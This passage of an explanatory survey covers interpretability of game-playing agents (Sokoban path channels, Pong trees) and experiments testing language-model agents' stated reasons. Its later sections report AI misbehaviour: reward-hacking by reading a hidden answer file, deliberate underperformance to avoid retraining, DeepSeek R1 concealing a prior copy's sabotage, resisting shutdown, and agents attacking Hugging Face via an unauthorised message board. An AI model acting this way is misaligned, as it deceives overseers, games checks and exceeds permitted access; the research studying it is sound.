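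A copy's score does not show whether it is faithful to the original. In the moon-landing game, Qian and colleagues copied one network into a tree that chose the same action in 78 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of the network's reward. A logistic regression chose the same action as the network in 73 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of its reward. The regression was by far the better policy, but it was clearly not doing the same thing as the network, since it earned almost twice the reward.

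A tree can agree with a network almost all the time and still use a different rule. For example, a network might move its paddle up when the opponent's paddle is above its own and down otherwise, while the tree uses the ball's height instead of the opponent's. If there are 100 possible heights, the agent's paddle is equally likely to be at any of them, and the opponent's is always one unit below the ball, then the two policies disagree only when the paddles are level, so they agree 99 per cent of the time. If the opponent then gets stuck at the bottom of the screen, the network always moves down while the tree continues to follow the ball, and they agree only about half the time. Anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network's moves were based on the ball's position.

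The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues could be misleading in this way. Its inputs do not include the opponent, so it cannot show reliance on the opponent, even if the network it was copied from did rely on it. Nobody has reported testing that network with the opponent hidden, but other networks trained on Pong failed that test. Leaving out the opponent may well have made the tree both a more reliable player than the network and a less accurate explanation of it.

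Bastani and colleagues note that in the toy game, the tree missed the ball in a situation where the original network did not, although both had perfect scores. They cannot tell whether the network fails somewhere else. The proof for the repaired tree therefore does not apply to the network.

VIPER reduces such differences by querying the network on states that the tree reaches. It cannot do this for situations that neither policy encounters during training, such as a game with a hidden opponent. A fairer test of an explanation is to make the same change for both policies and check whether their actions change in the same way. Delfosse and colleagues did something close to this. The tree from their concept-based agent suggested that the opponent's paddle mattered, so they hid the opponent from separately trained image-based networks, which also failed. The evidence about those networks came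 from this intervention rather than from the tree.

If a tree and a network respond alike to many such changes, they probably depend on the same things. But the network may still not use anything like a series of yes-or-no tests, and finding out what it computes requires looking at its activations.

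## A Sokoban agent whose plan was found inside the network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Researchers have found that the activations of a network that plays the game well represent its future moves, and they have worked out much of how its weights produce these representations. This kind of work, which tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network carries out, is called mechanistic interpretability.

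### Why extra time helped

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A box pushed into a corner, for example, can't be moved again. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

Many game-playing programs handle such problems by using a model of the game to predict where each move would lead, and searching through the possibilities before choosing. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without giving them a model or a search procedure. One network solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest of three sets, while a conventional image network with about 26 times as many parameters solved 96 per cent.

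The successful network has three layers with memory. For every move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each round is called a "tick". Its memory carries over to the next move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the level, so the whole network has 96 channels. The original had about two million parameters. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and published a smaller version for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It has 1.29 million parameters, a little over a third as many as the maze network.

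Guez and colleagues then made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while it kept receiving the same picture. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A network that only matched each picture to a habitual move should not benefit from the extra steps. The researchers concluded that training had produced a form of planning, but they deliberately defined planning by behaviour, such as making good use of extra time, so their experiments did not show what the network was computing.

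The agent also takes extra time without being forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then took the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Circling seems mostly to give the agent more computation before an irreversible push. On levels that it solves only with extra time, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it doesn't get that time.

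### Reading planned moves off the activations

To find out whether the network really plans, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first said what would count. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained their own copy of the network and guessed that any plan would be stored square by square. For each square, they looked for two facts:

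- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction.

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers let the agent finish its games, labelled every square with what happened next, and trained a probe (a small model that reads a chosen fact off a network's activations) to give those labels in advance. Their probe is about as simple as possible. If g is the list of 32 activations that a layer stores for one square, the probe calculates a score

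l_k = w_k · g

for each answer k, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Five answers with 32 weights each make 160 weights.

The probe's small size matters because a large probe might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading off the network's solution. As a check, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw picture of the level, and these did far worse. Probes that were also given the activations of the eight neighbouring squares did hardly any better than those given only one square's, so the network evidently stores the information about a square in that square's own activations.

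When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the level, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, and found that the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over those ticks. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a direct route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the direct one turned out to be blocked. This looks like evaluation, although the evidence consists of examples the researchers selected.

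### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), to the earlier braking network and give it a weight of zero in the output. At (5, 1) the new unit's activation is 6, which is the width of the lane, so a probe could read the width from it perfectly. But if we change that activation from 6 to 20, the output is still 4 and the car brakes as before.

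Bush and colleagues therefore pushed the activations in the direction of the weights w_k that the probe uses to recognise an answer, replacing g with g + w_k at selected squares. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for its initial direction. They used two sets of 200 levels, one with routes for the agent and the other with routes for a box. Each set consisted of rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

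They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same changes with random weights of similar size. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
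| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe weights did much better in every case, but the random weights also worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, the random weights' results varied between sets, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Disturbing the short route with random weights is apparently sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking it. The strongest evidence is therefore the result for boxes in the third layer, where random changes almost never worked.

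Levels built by hand for an experiment may be unusually easy to influence. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels, where they needed a more precise intervention. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they raised a chosen score to a target value α with the smallest possible change to the activations h:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's list of weights and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. With two activations, h = (1, 1) and p = (3, 4), the score is 7 and ‖p‖² is 25. To raise the score to 32, the formula adds p once, which gives (4, 5), and 3 × 4 + 4 × 5 is indeed 32. They also set the scores for the competing directions to zero.

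| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The probe for the agent's direction predicts fairly well, but using it to change the activations rarely changes what the agent does. A reader who looked only at the middle column would have thought that the network relied on all four facts.

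However, a failed intervention is weak evidence. The researchers changed the activations at only one square, so the other squares still contained the old plan. The agent also tended to avoid pushes that would trap a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent.

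### Channels that store future moves

Probes show where to find a plan but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went through all 96 channels by hand and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. Twenty channels encode box moves in this way, ten encode the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mark where things are (mainly targets), eight pick out the next move, and 21 are unlabeled because the researchers could not tell what they do.

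To check the labels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the path group is larger, they also tested 37 path channels chosen at random, which still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

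Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two plans for one square. If the agent has to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down across it, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

The network builds these plans with kernels. A kernel is a small table of weights, here 3 by 3, that determines how the activations around a square affect the activation at that square. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board. A small level, modelled on one that the researchers constructed, shows how the kernels work together:

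| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | floor | wall | floor |
| Row 3 | floor | floor | target |

The floor around these nine squares is free, so the agent can get behind the box. It can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice, and both routes are equally long.

First, the part of the network that reads the picture activates "box down" and "box right" at the box's square. It also activates "box right" in the middle of row 3 and "box down" in the middle of column 3, the pushes that would end on the target.

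Next, plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces. If the agent pushes a box down from row 1, the box will be in row 2, so the forward kernel activates "box down" there. A backward kernel works back from the target. A box that the agent pushes right from the middle of row 3 could have come from column 1, so this kernel activates "box right" there too. Weaker kernels join the pieces at the corner, where the direction changes from down to right. The same thing happens along the other route. The wall and the target add negative values, which stop a route from entering the wall or continuing past the target.

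Now both routes exist, and "box down" and "box right" are both active at the box's square. The channels for different directions suppress each other, so the stronger soon shuts off the weaker. The learned weights slightly favour "down", which breaks the tie. The extension kernels pass the result along the two routes, and the route that begins with a push to the right fades. Finally, channels for the agent copy the plan one square higher, since the agent has to stand above the box to push it down, and other channels extract the next move.

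In the level the researchers designed, both routes were visible after the second tick, and the network settled on one four ticks later. When the researchers removed the weights through which "box down" and "box right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active, which is good evidence that those weights produce the choice.

The same kernels remove dead-end routes. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route, weakening it and letting another route take over. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of change stopped a route from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative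 values in those channels have other uses, such as in the competition between directions.

### What this explanation adds

The account of the kernels shows that the agent usually takes the shortest route because shorter routes connect first. Nothing in the path channels represents the length of a route, so the agent does not prefer short routes as such, though it appears to. When the researchers gave the network a level with a route of 13 squares and another of seven, and set its memory so that both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route.

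The analysis also explained one of the agent's failures and suggested a repair. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), but it can run on larger ones with a different output stage. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones because the activations faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. It still failed on much larger levels, and larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

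Steering the agent by changing the box channels directly produced the intended move 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The agent channels did much better than their probe, at 53.2 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to cases where the agent is pushing a box, because the agent channels have no influence then.

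No one has measured how much of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. About 22 per cent of the channels are unlabelled, but this is a poor measure of unexplained behaviour, since some channels matter far more than others. Even the labelled channels carry information that their labels leave out. A weighted sum of the features named in the labels reproduced the activations of the box channels with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because the sum omits things like rejected routes.

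The researchers also list behaviour they cannot explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box for a while, switches to another and then returns to the first, and they do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change its route for no apparent reason. A person who knew the whole published account could therefore still mispredict what the agent does on a particular level.

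Taufeeque and colleagues believe their description is the most detailed of any network this complex. In the earlier study they thought, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans and choose the most valuable. They now describe rival routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, and they liken the strength of a route's activations to an estimate of its value. They found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights, so the result isn't peculiar to one training run.

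### From Sokoban to chess

Sokoban suits this kind of work because the game takes place on a grid, the network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, and its kernels pass information between neighbouring squares. Researchers can lay the activations over the level and see the plan almost like a drawing. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a network with a different design may learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

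Chess programs are a harder test because they play better than any person. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead within its own computation. Bush and colleagues note that this work did not investigate a wider ability to plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe the evidence as covering a few steps. In Sokoban, a probe could predict over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance, but planning that far ahead is easier there because a chess player's moves depend on what the opponent does.

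Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. Work like this addresses Tyka's complaint that the knowledge ends up in the network and not in us. It does not replace a description like the one for Sokoban, because a player can learn a useful concept without knowing how the network computes it or which of AlphaZero's moves depend on it.

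### The dispute over large networks

A language model can have tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and its inputs are not arranged in a grid. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone will ever reverse-engineer such a model. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. Like Rudin, they reason that an explanation that captured everything would make the complex model unnecessary. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

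The Sokoban work supports part of this argument. A page of text describes the network's main algorithm but omits details such as the odd changes of route that would surprise a user. That description still made it possible to predict that the agent would choose a longer route under certain conditions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". They cite DeepMind's months-long effort to find the units responsible for a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The units it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They also cite sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people can hopefully name. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

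These are serious disappointments, but the essay's case against saliency maps is weaker. It says the maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network, but Adebayo and colleagues found this for only some kinds of map. Most saliency maps also aren't designed to describe a network's algorithm, so we can learn little from their failures about attempts to describe one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott do want researchers to look inside networks. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units and then strengthen or weaken them. Bush and colleagues did something similar to the Sokoban agent when they found a direction in its activations and pushed along it. This redirected boxes nearly as well as the later, more detailed method. But it would not have revealed why the agent fails on large levels. To learn that, the researchers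 had to study how the kernels extend a route.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had made the opposite case a month earlier in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that people cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in a model without knowing how it works, and that questioning the model is an unreliable way to detect deception. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults before a model is used. As evidence of progress, he cites more than 30 million features that Anthropic found in one medium-sized model, and work that traces how features combine to produce an answer. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3 per cent.

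Amodei's most relevant evidence is an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The organisers knew the right answer, as with the hint pixels planted in the Atari games, so the experiment doesn't show that a team would find a fault nobody had planted. Amodei also doesn't say how the teams would have done without the tools.

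The disagreement is partly about whether networks contain anything people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that a model's reasoning consists of steps that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The path channels are a good example, but finding them in a million-parameter network that plays on a grid cannot establish the view for language models.

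A researcher can find a correct part of a mechanism and mistake it for the whole. Suppose a car's control system contains two copies of the braking network, and the car brakes if either copy's output is above 2. One researcher disables the second copy, sees that the car behaves as before, and concludes that the first copy is the mechanism, while another disables the first and concludes that it is the second. Each has found a circuit, meaning a part of a network that carries out a task, and each circuit accounts for all of the car's behaviour. They would have to disable both copies to find the complete mechanism. Large networks may contain many overlapping circuits, so showing that one of them reproduces a behaviour does not prove that it is the only explanation, or the one that matters when conditions change.

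Researchers in the field acknowledge that much remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and late that year Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper, turned to more modest aims. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will not succeed. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

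## Language-model agents and the reasons given for their actions

The Sokoban agent outputs only moves, so researchers had to reconstruct its plan from its activations. An agent built on a language model writes out its plan in ordinary sentences and usually gives reasons for it. Those reasons may not match what produced the action, so the agent may be harder to explain than it seems. Checking the reasons requires interventions like the one that separated the coin from the end of the level.

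### A policy that writes before it acts

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers turn the model into an agent by having the software treat some of what the model writes as commands. If the model writes a command to open a file, the software opens the file and adds its contents to the text, and the model continues from there.

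For a language-model agent, the state s is the whole text so far, including the user's instructions and the results of earlier commands, and the action a is the next command. Training sets the model's weights, which determine the probabilities π(a|s), so the agent has a learned, stochastic policy. Engineers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of mostly human writing, which amounts to behaviour cloning on text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model when a program it writes passes its tests.

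Many current agents write a chain of thought before they act. If x is the text before this working starts and c is the working, the probability of an action is

π(a|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(a|x, c),

where the sum runs over everything the model might write as working. Because c is part of the input when the model chooses its action, the written reasons can affect what it does. The explanations in Lipton's early example could not, since a second model produced them from the first model's internal state.

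The reasons may still have no effect on the action. Suppose a driving model writes either "the kerb is close" or "the road is clear" before it acts. If it brakes 95 per cent of the time after the first sentence and 5 per cent of the time after the second, the written reason affects the action. If it brakes 95 per cent of the time after either sentence, something else in x determines the action. A person who sees only one run, in which the model wrote "the kerb is close" and braked, cannot tell which is true.

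The model's written reasoning can also be misleading even when it affects the action. The model might write "the kerb is close" because it detected a white line, and then brake because of that sentence. The sentence would be a cause of the braking but would misstate what the braking ultimately depended on, which was the white line.

Agents also give reasons in notes attached to their commands and in answers to questions asked afterward. An answer given after the action cannot have influenced it, so it is a post-hoc explanation and can be as unreliable as a person's account of their own motives.

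### An email to investors

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model acts as it does when several motives are plausible. In their main example, an agent must improve an email asking investors to fund a technology company. A legal review in the company's documents shows that its biggest client is a government security agency in Myanmar that uses the product to track an ethnic minority. The agent can warn the investors, refuse the task, or polish the email without mentioning the client.

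Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, disclosed the problem in 65 per cent of runs. DeepSeek v3.2 never did. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, Kimi K2.5 added no warnings. In less than 10 per cent of runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. The researchers left these runs out of the analysis, though the model behaved nearly the same way in them as in the others.

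The researchers then read the chains of thought and listed the motives they found: human rights, the law, investors who lacked important information, and the company's reputation. The chains of thought also mentioned that nobody regularly reviewed the automated workflow's logs. The researchers treated this as a condition that might make the model more likely to act on its concerns, not as a motive.

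To test these candidates, they changed one part of the documents or instructions at a time and ran the agent again:

| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that people rarely review the logs | 51% |
| The legal review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The legal review states that the business is lawful | 56% |
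| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Disclosure would cause the company significant damage | 64% |
| Several major factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content cut disclosure by 30 percentage points, the largest effect of these single changes. Singh and colleagues describe this effect as roughly three times as large as any other. That ratio holds against the other motives, but leaving out the remark about the logs cut disclosure by 14 points, almost half as much.

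Without the ethical content, over a third of runs still ended in disclosure, so ethics was not the only reason. One reason can also hide the effect of another, as in the earlier example of the driving network that brakes for either a white line or a kerb. Suppose a model has three independent reasons to disclose, which are enough alone in 50, 20 and 10 per cent of runs. It discloses in 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64 per cent of runs. Removing the weakest reason lowers this only to 60 per cent. If the experimenter has already removed the other two, removing the weakest lowers the rate from 10 per cent to zero.

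The researchers found a similar pattern when they moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden. In the original documents, the move made little difference to the disclosure rate. After they had removed several other factors but left a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself, it still made little difference, lowering the rate from 18 to 13 per cent. Once they removed that cue too, changing the country lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent. An investigator who tested only one factor at a time would have concluded that the country hardly mattered.

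### Who receives the email

Singh and colleagues also changed the recipient while keeping everything else the same. The agent disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 65 per cent of those to new investors and 56 per cent of those to a company considering buying the business. The rate was 29 per cent for a reporter, 23 per cent for a licensing regulator, 16 per cent for an internal newsletter and 11 per cent for landlords.

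If objection to the surveillance were the only reason for disclosing it, the disclosure rates should have been similar for all recipients. The researchers conclude that Kimi K2.5 disclosed it mainly to protect recipients who were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts. They also asked the model to choose an explanation for each of 70 runs in which it had warned investors. The options included investors' ability to hold the company to account, but all 70 times the model chose the explanation that investors would otherwise act on incomplete information.

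Replacing the investors with landlords cut disclosure by 54 points, far more than removing the ethical content did, which does not fit easily with the finding that ethics was the largest driver. Yet stating that investors faced no risk cut disclosure by only 11 points, although both changes concern the recipient's financial interests. These results could be reconciled if the model objects to the surveillance but considers the email a suitable place to say so only for some recipients. If so, the size of an effect depends on which version of a factor the experimenter changes, and ranking motives by effect size is less meaningful than it appears.

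Singh and colleagues take the low rates for the reporter and the regulator as evidence that public accountability was not the main motive. But a model that cared about accountability might still hesitate to give a company's internal legal review to a reporter, because that is a more drastic step than telling the company's board.

### Reasons cited and reasons that mattered

In another version, the agent had to attach a note explaining each change it made to the email. This did not substantially alter how often it disclosed the surveillance. The researchers had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, count the motives in the notes, and the counts can be set beside the effects of the edits:

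| Motive | Disclosing runs whose notes cited it | Fall in disclosure after the matching edit |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 9 points |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | 30 points |

Of the three motives, the one the model cited least often had the largest effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may overstate motives that sound like obligations. A reader with only the notes would probably have concluded that the agent was worried mainly about investors and the law.

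The table exaggerates the mismatch, though the mismatch is real. The notes show how often the model mentioned a motive, not how much weight it gave that motive. A person might also mention the law in every such note even if something else troubled them more. When the researchers asked the model to rank its five main motives after a disclosing run, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the results of the edits. The results for different recipients also suggest that protecting investors mattered more than the 11-point fall implies.

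The notes were a poor guide to the relative importance of the model's motives, but they did reflect what was in the documents. After the researchers replaced the tracking of people with the tracking of vehicles, human rights no longer appeared in the notes, and the share citing ethics fell from 84 to 26 per cent.

A model's account of its actions can change with how the question is worded. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 using unreliable hints. It could cheat by reading the file that contained the number, and it did so in 76.8 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether reading the file had been a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80 per cent of the time, but it never did when they asked in the third person. At least one of these answers is therefore poor evidence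 of how the model assessed the action while it was cheating.

### What a changed prompt changes

The argument that ethics is the main motive depends on an edit to the documents, and Singh and colleagues warn that it is hard to know what such an edit changes. Rewriting a sentence can change how a model interprets the whole task, whereas moving the coin in CoinRun changed one object on the screen.

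To test whether the pressure of a formal assessment encouraged cheating, the researchers presented the secret-number task as a casual guessing game instead. Cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. But the chains of thought showed that the model more often treated the casual version as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to look for the file. The researchers think the two effects partly cancelled each other out, so the fall probably understates how much the formal setting mattered.

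An edit can also fail to have its intended effect. In an arithmetic test, a document stated that a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would have its ability trained away. DeepSeek R1 deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5 per cent of runs. Its chains of thought were full of confusion about whether the user wanted a high or a low score, so the wrong answers may not have been self-preservation, although they looked like it. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9 per cent of runs. Many of its chains of thought acknowledged the new sentence and then concluded that the document mattered more.

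More thorough changes reduced deliberate failure to 4.2 per cent for R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero for OpenAI's o3. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion explains nearly all of this behaviour, but they are less sure about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* collects similar cases. In one, a model kept working on maths problems despite an instruction to allow itself to be shut down, but stopped doing so once the experimenters made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one particular tool when that tool was corrupted. It followed the rule after the experimenters explained what to do if the tool failed.

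These results are good evidence that confusion played a part, but they do not establish that it was the only cause. A clearer instruction is also a firmer order, which might be enough to overcome some other motive. One change in the arithmetic test moved the threat into a list of revisions that the user supposedly did not want the model to see. The threat was still in force but may have become less prominent. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to make the instructions clear while keeping the threat just as prominent, and no wording does this perfectly.

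Singh and colleagues recommend making the same change in several ways, then reading the chains of thought to see whether the model understood each version as intended. If versions with different side effects all shift the behaviour in the same direction, the side effects are less likely to explain the result. Reading the chains of thought for this purpose assumes that they show how the model interpreted its task, and that assumption also needs testing.

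### Testing the chain of thought

In one common test of faithfulness, experimenters ask a model a set of questions, then ask them again with a clue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, it has probably used the clue, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought reveals this use. Suppose a model chooses the suggested answer to 10 of 100 questions without the clue and to 60 with it. The clue then accounts for about 50 answers. If the chain of thought reveals the clue's use in 20 of those cases, it is faithful in this respect about 40 per cent of the time.

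How much a model's chain of thought reveals depends on how much the model needs it. METR (2025), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that when a model could use a clue only with the help of its chain of thought, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. A model that has to decode a clue in several steps must write down intermediate results to complete them, whereas it can use a clue such as "the answer is B" without mentioning it. METR also found that monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

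A large language model can often add two numbers without written working. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it had done an addition differed from the mechanism they found inside it. To add 27 and 46, a pupil adds 7 and 6, writes 3, carries 1 and adds the tens. A network could instead estimate that the answer lies between 68 and 77 and separately work out that it ends in 3. Both methods give 73, so the answer does not show which one the model used. A model that has learned from textbooks might describe carrying the 1 whichever method it had used.

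Researchers can also intervene directly on the chain of thought, as Singh and colleagues did in an experiment with DeepSeek R1. The model took a maths test and found a note in which a supposed earlier copy of itself explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When R1 then had to report whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. In its chains of thought, it often argued that it should be consistent with the earlier copy because they were the same model.

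Two interventions support this account. When the note came from a human whistleblower instead, concealment fell to 7.4 per cent, a much steeper fall than for the other models tested. When the researchers repeatedly deleted sentences about the earlier copy as R1 wrote them, and had it write something else, concealment fell to 33 per cent, so these sentences did influence what R1 did next. But deleting them had a much smaller effect than changing who wrote the note. R1 may have responded to the note's author partly in ways it did not write down, or other sentences may have expressed the same idea.

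The researchers also measured how single sentences affected the rate of concealment. They had R1 continue 50 times from just before a sentence and 50 times from just after it, and subtracted the first rate from the second. In one run, a sentence observing that the earlier copy had already done the tampering raised the rate by 20.7 percentage points. They did this for only two runs, so the result illustrates the method more than it shows how R1 behaves in general.

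### Why an incomplete account can still help

A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it omits some of what affected the action. Singh and colleagues found all the motives they tested in the funding case by reading the model's chain of thought. Without it, they would have had to guess which of the many details in the documents to change. Atrey and colleagues likewise treated saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, but text can express hypotheses that a bright patch on a screen cannot, such as "the investors lack important information".

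A model's chain of thought can also predict its behaviour. In the secret-number task, whether Kimi K2 Thinking considered cheating in its chain of thought predicted whether it cheated, with an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. An engineer can use that prediction to stop the agent before it opens the file, without knowing everything that led the model to consider cheating.

Text that mentions a hidden motive is generally stronger evidence for the motive than the absence of such text is against it. Suppose a model has a hidden motive in 10 per cent of runs, and writes about it in 40 per cent of those runs and never in others. Finding the motive in the text then makes its presence certain, while not finding it lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to about 6. In practice, models also write about motives that turn out to have little effect, so even an explicit statement of a motive, such as R1's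 remarks about failing on purpose in order to be deployed, needs checking.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards, and it attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The agents had written at length about what they were doing, so investigators had an unusually large record to help them explain a serious incident.

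Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra came from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

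Each agent's task was to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The task was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution that did not use the intended flaw. Much of what the agents did was a response to this expected check, which OpenAI had not set up.

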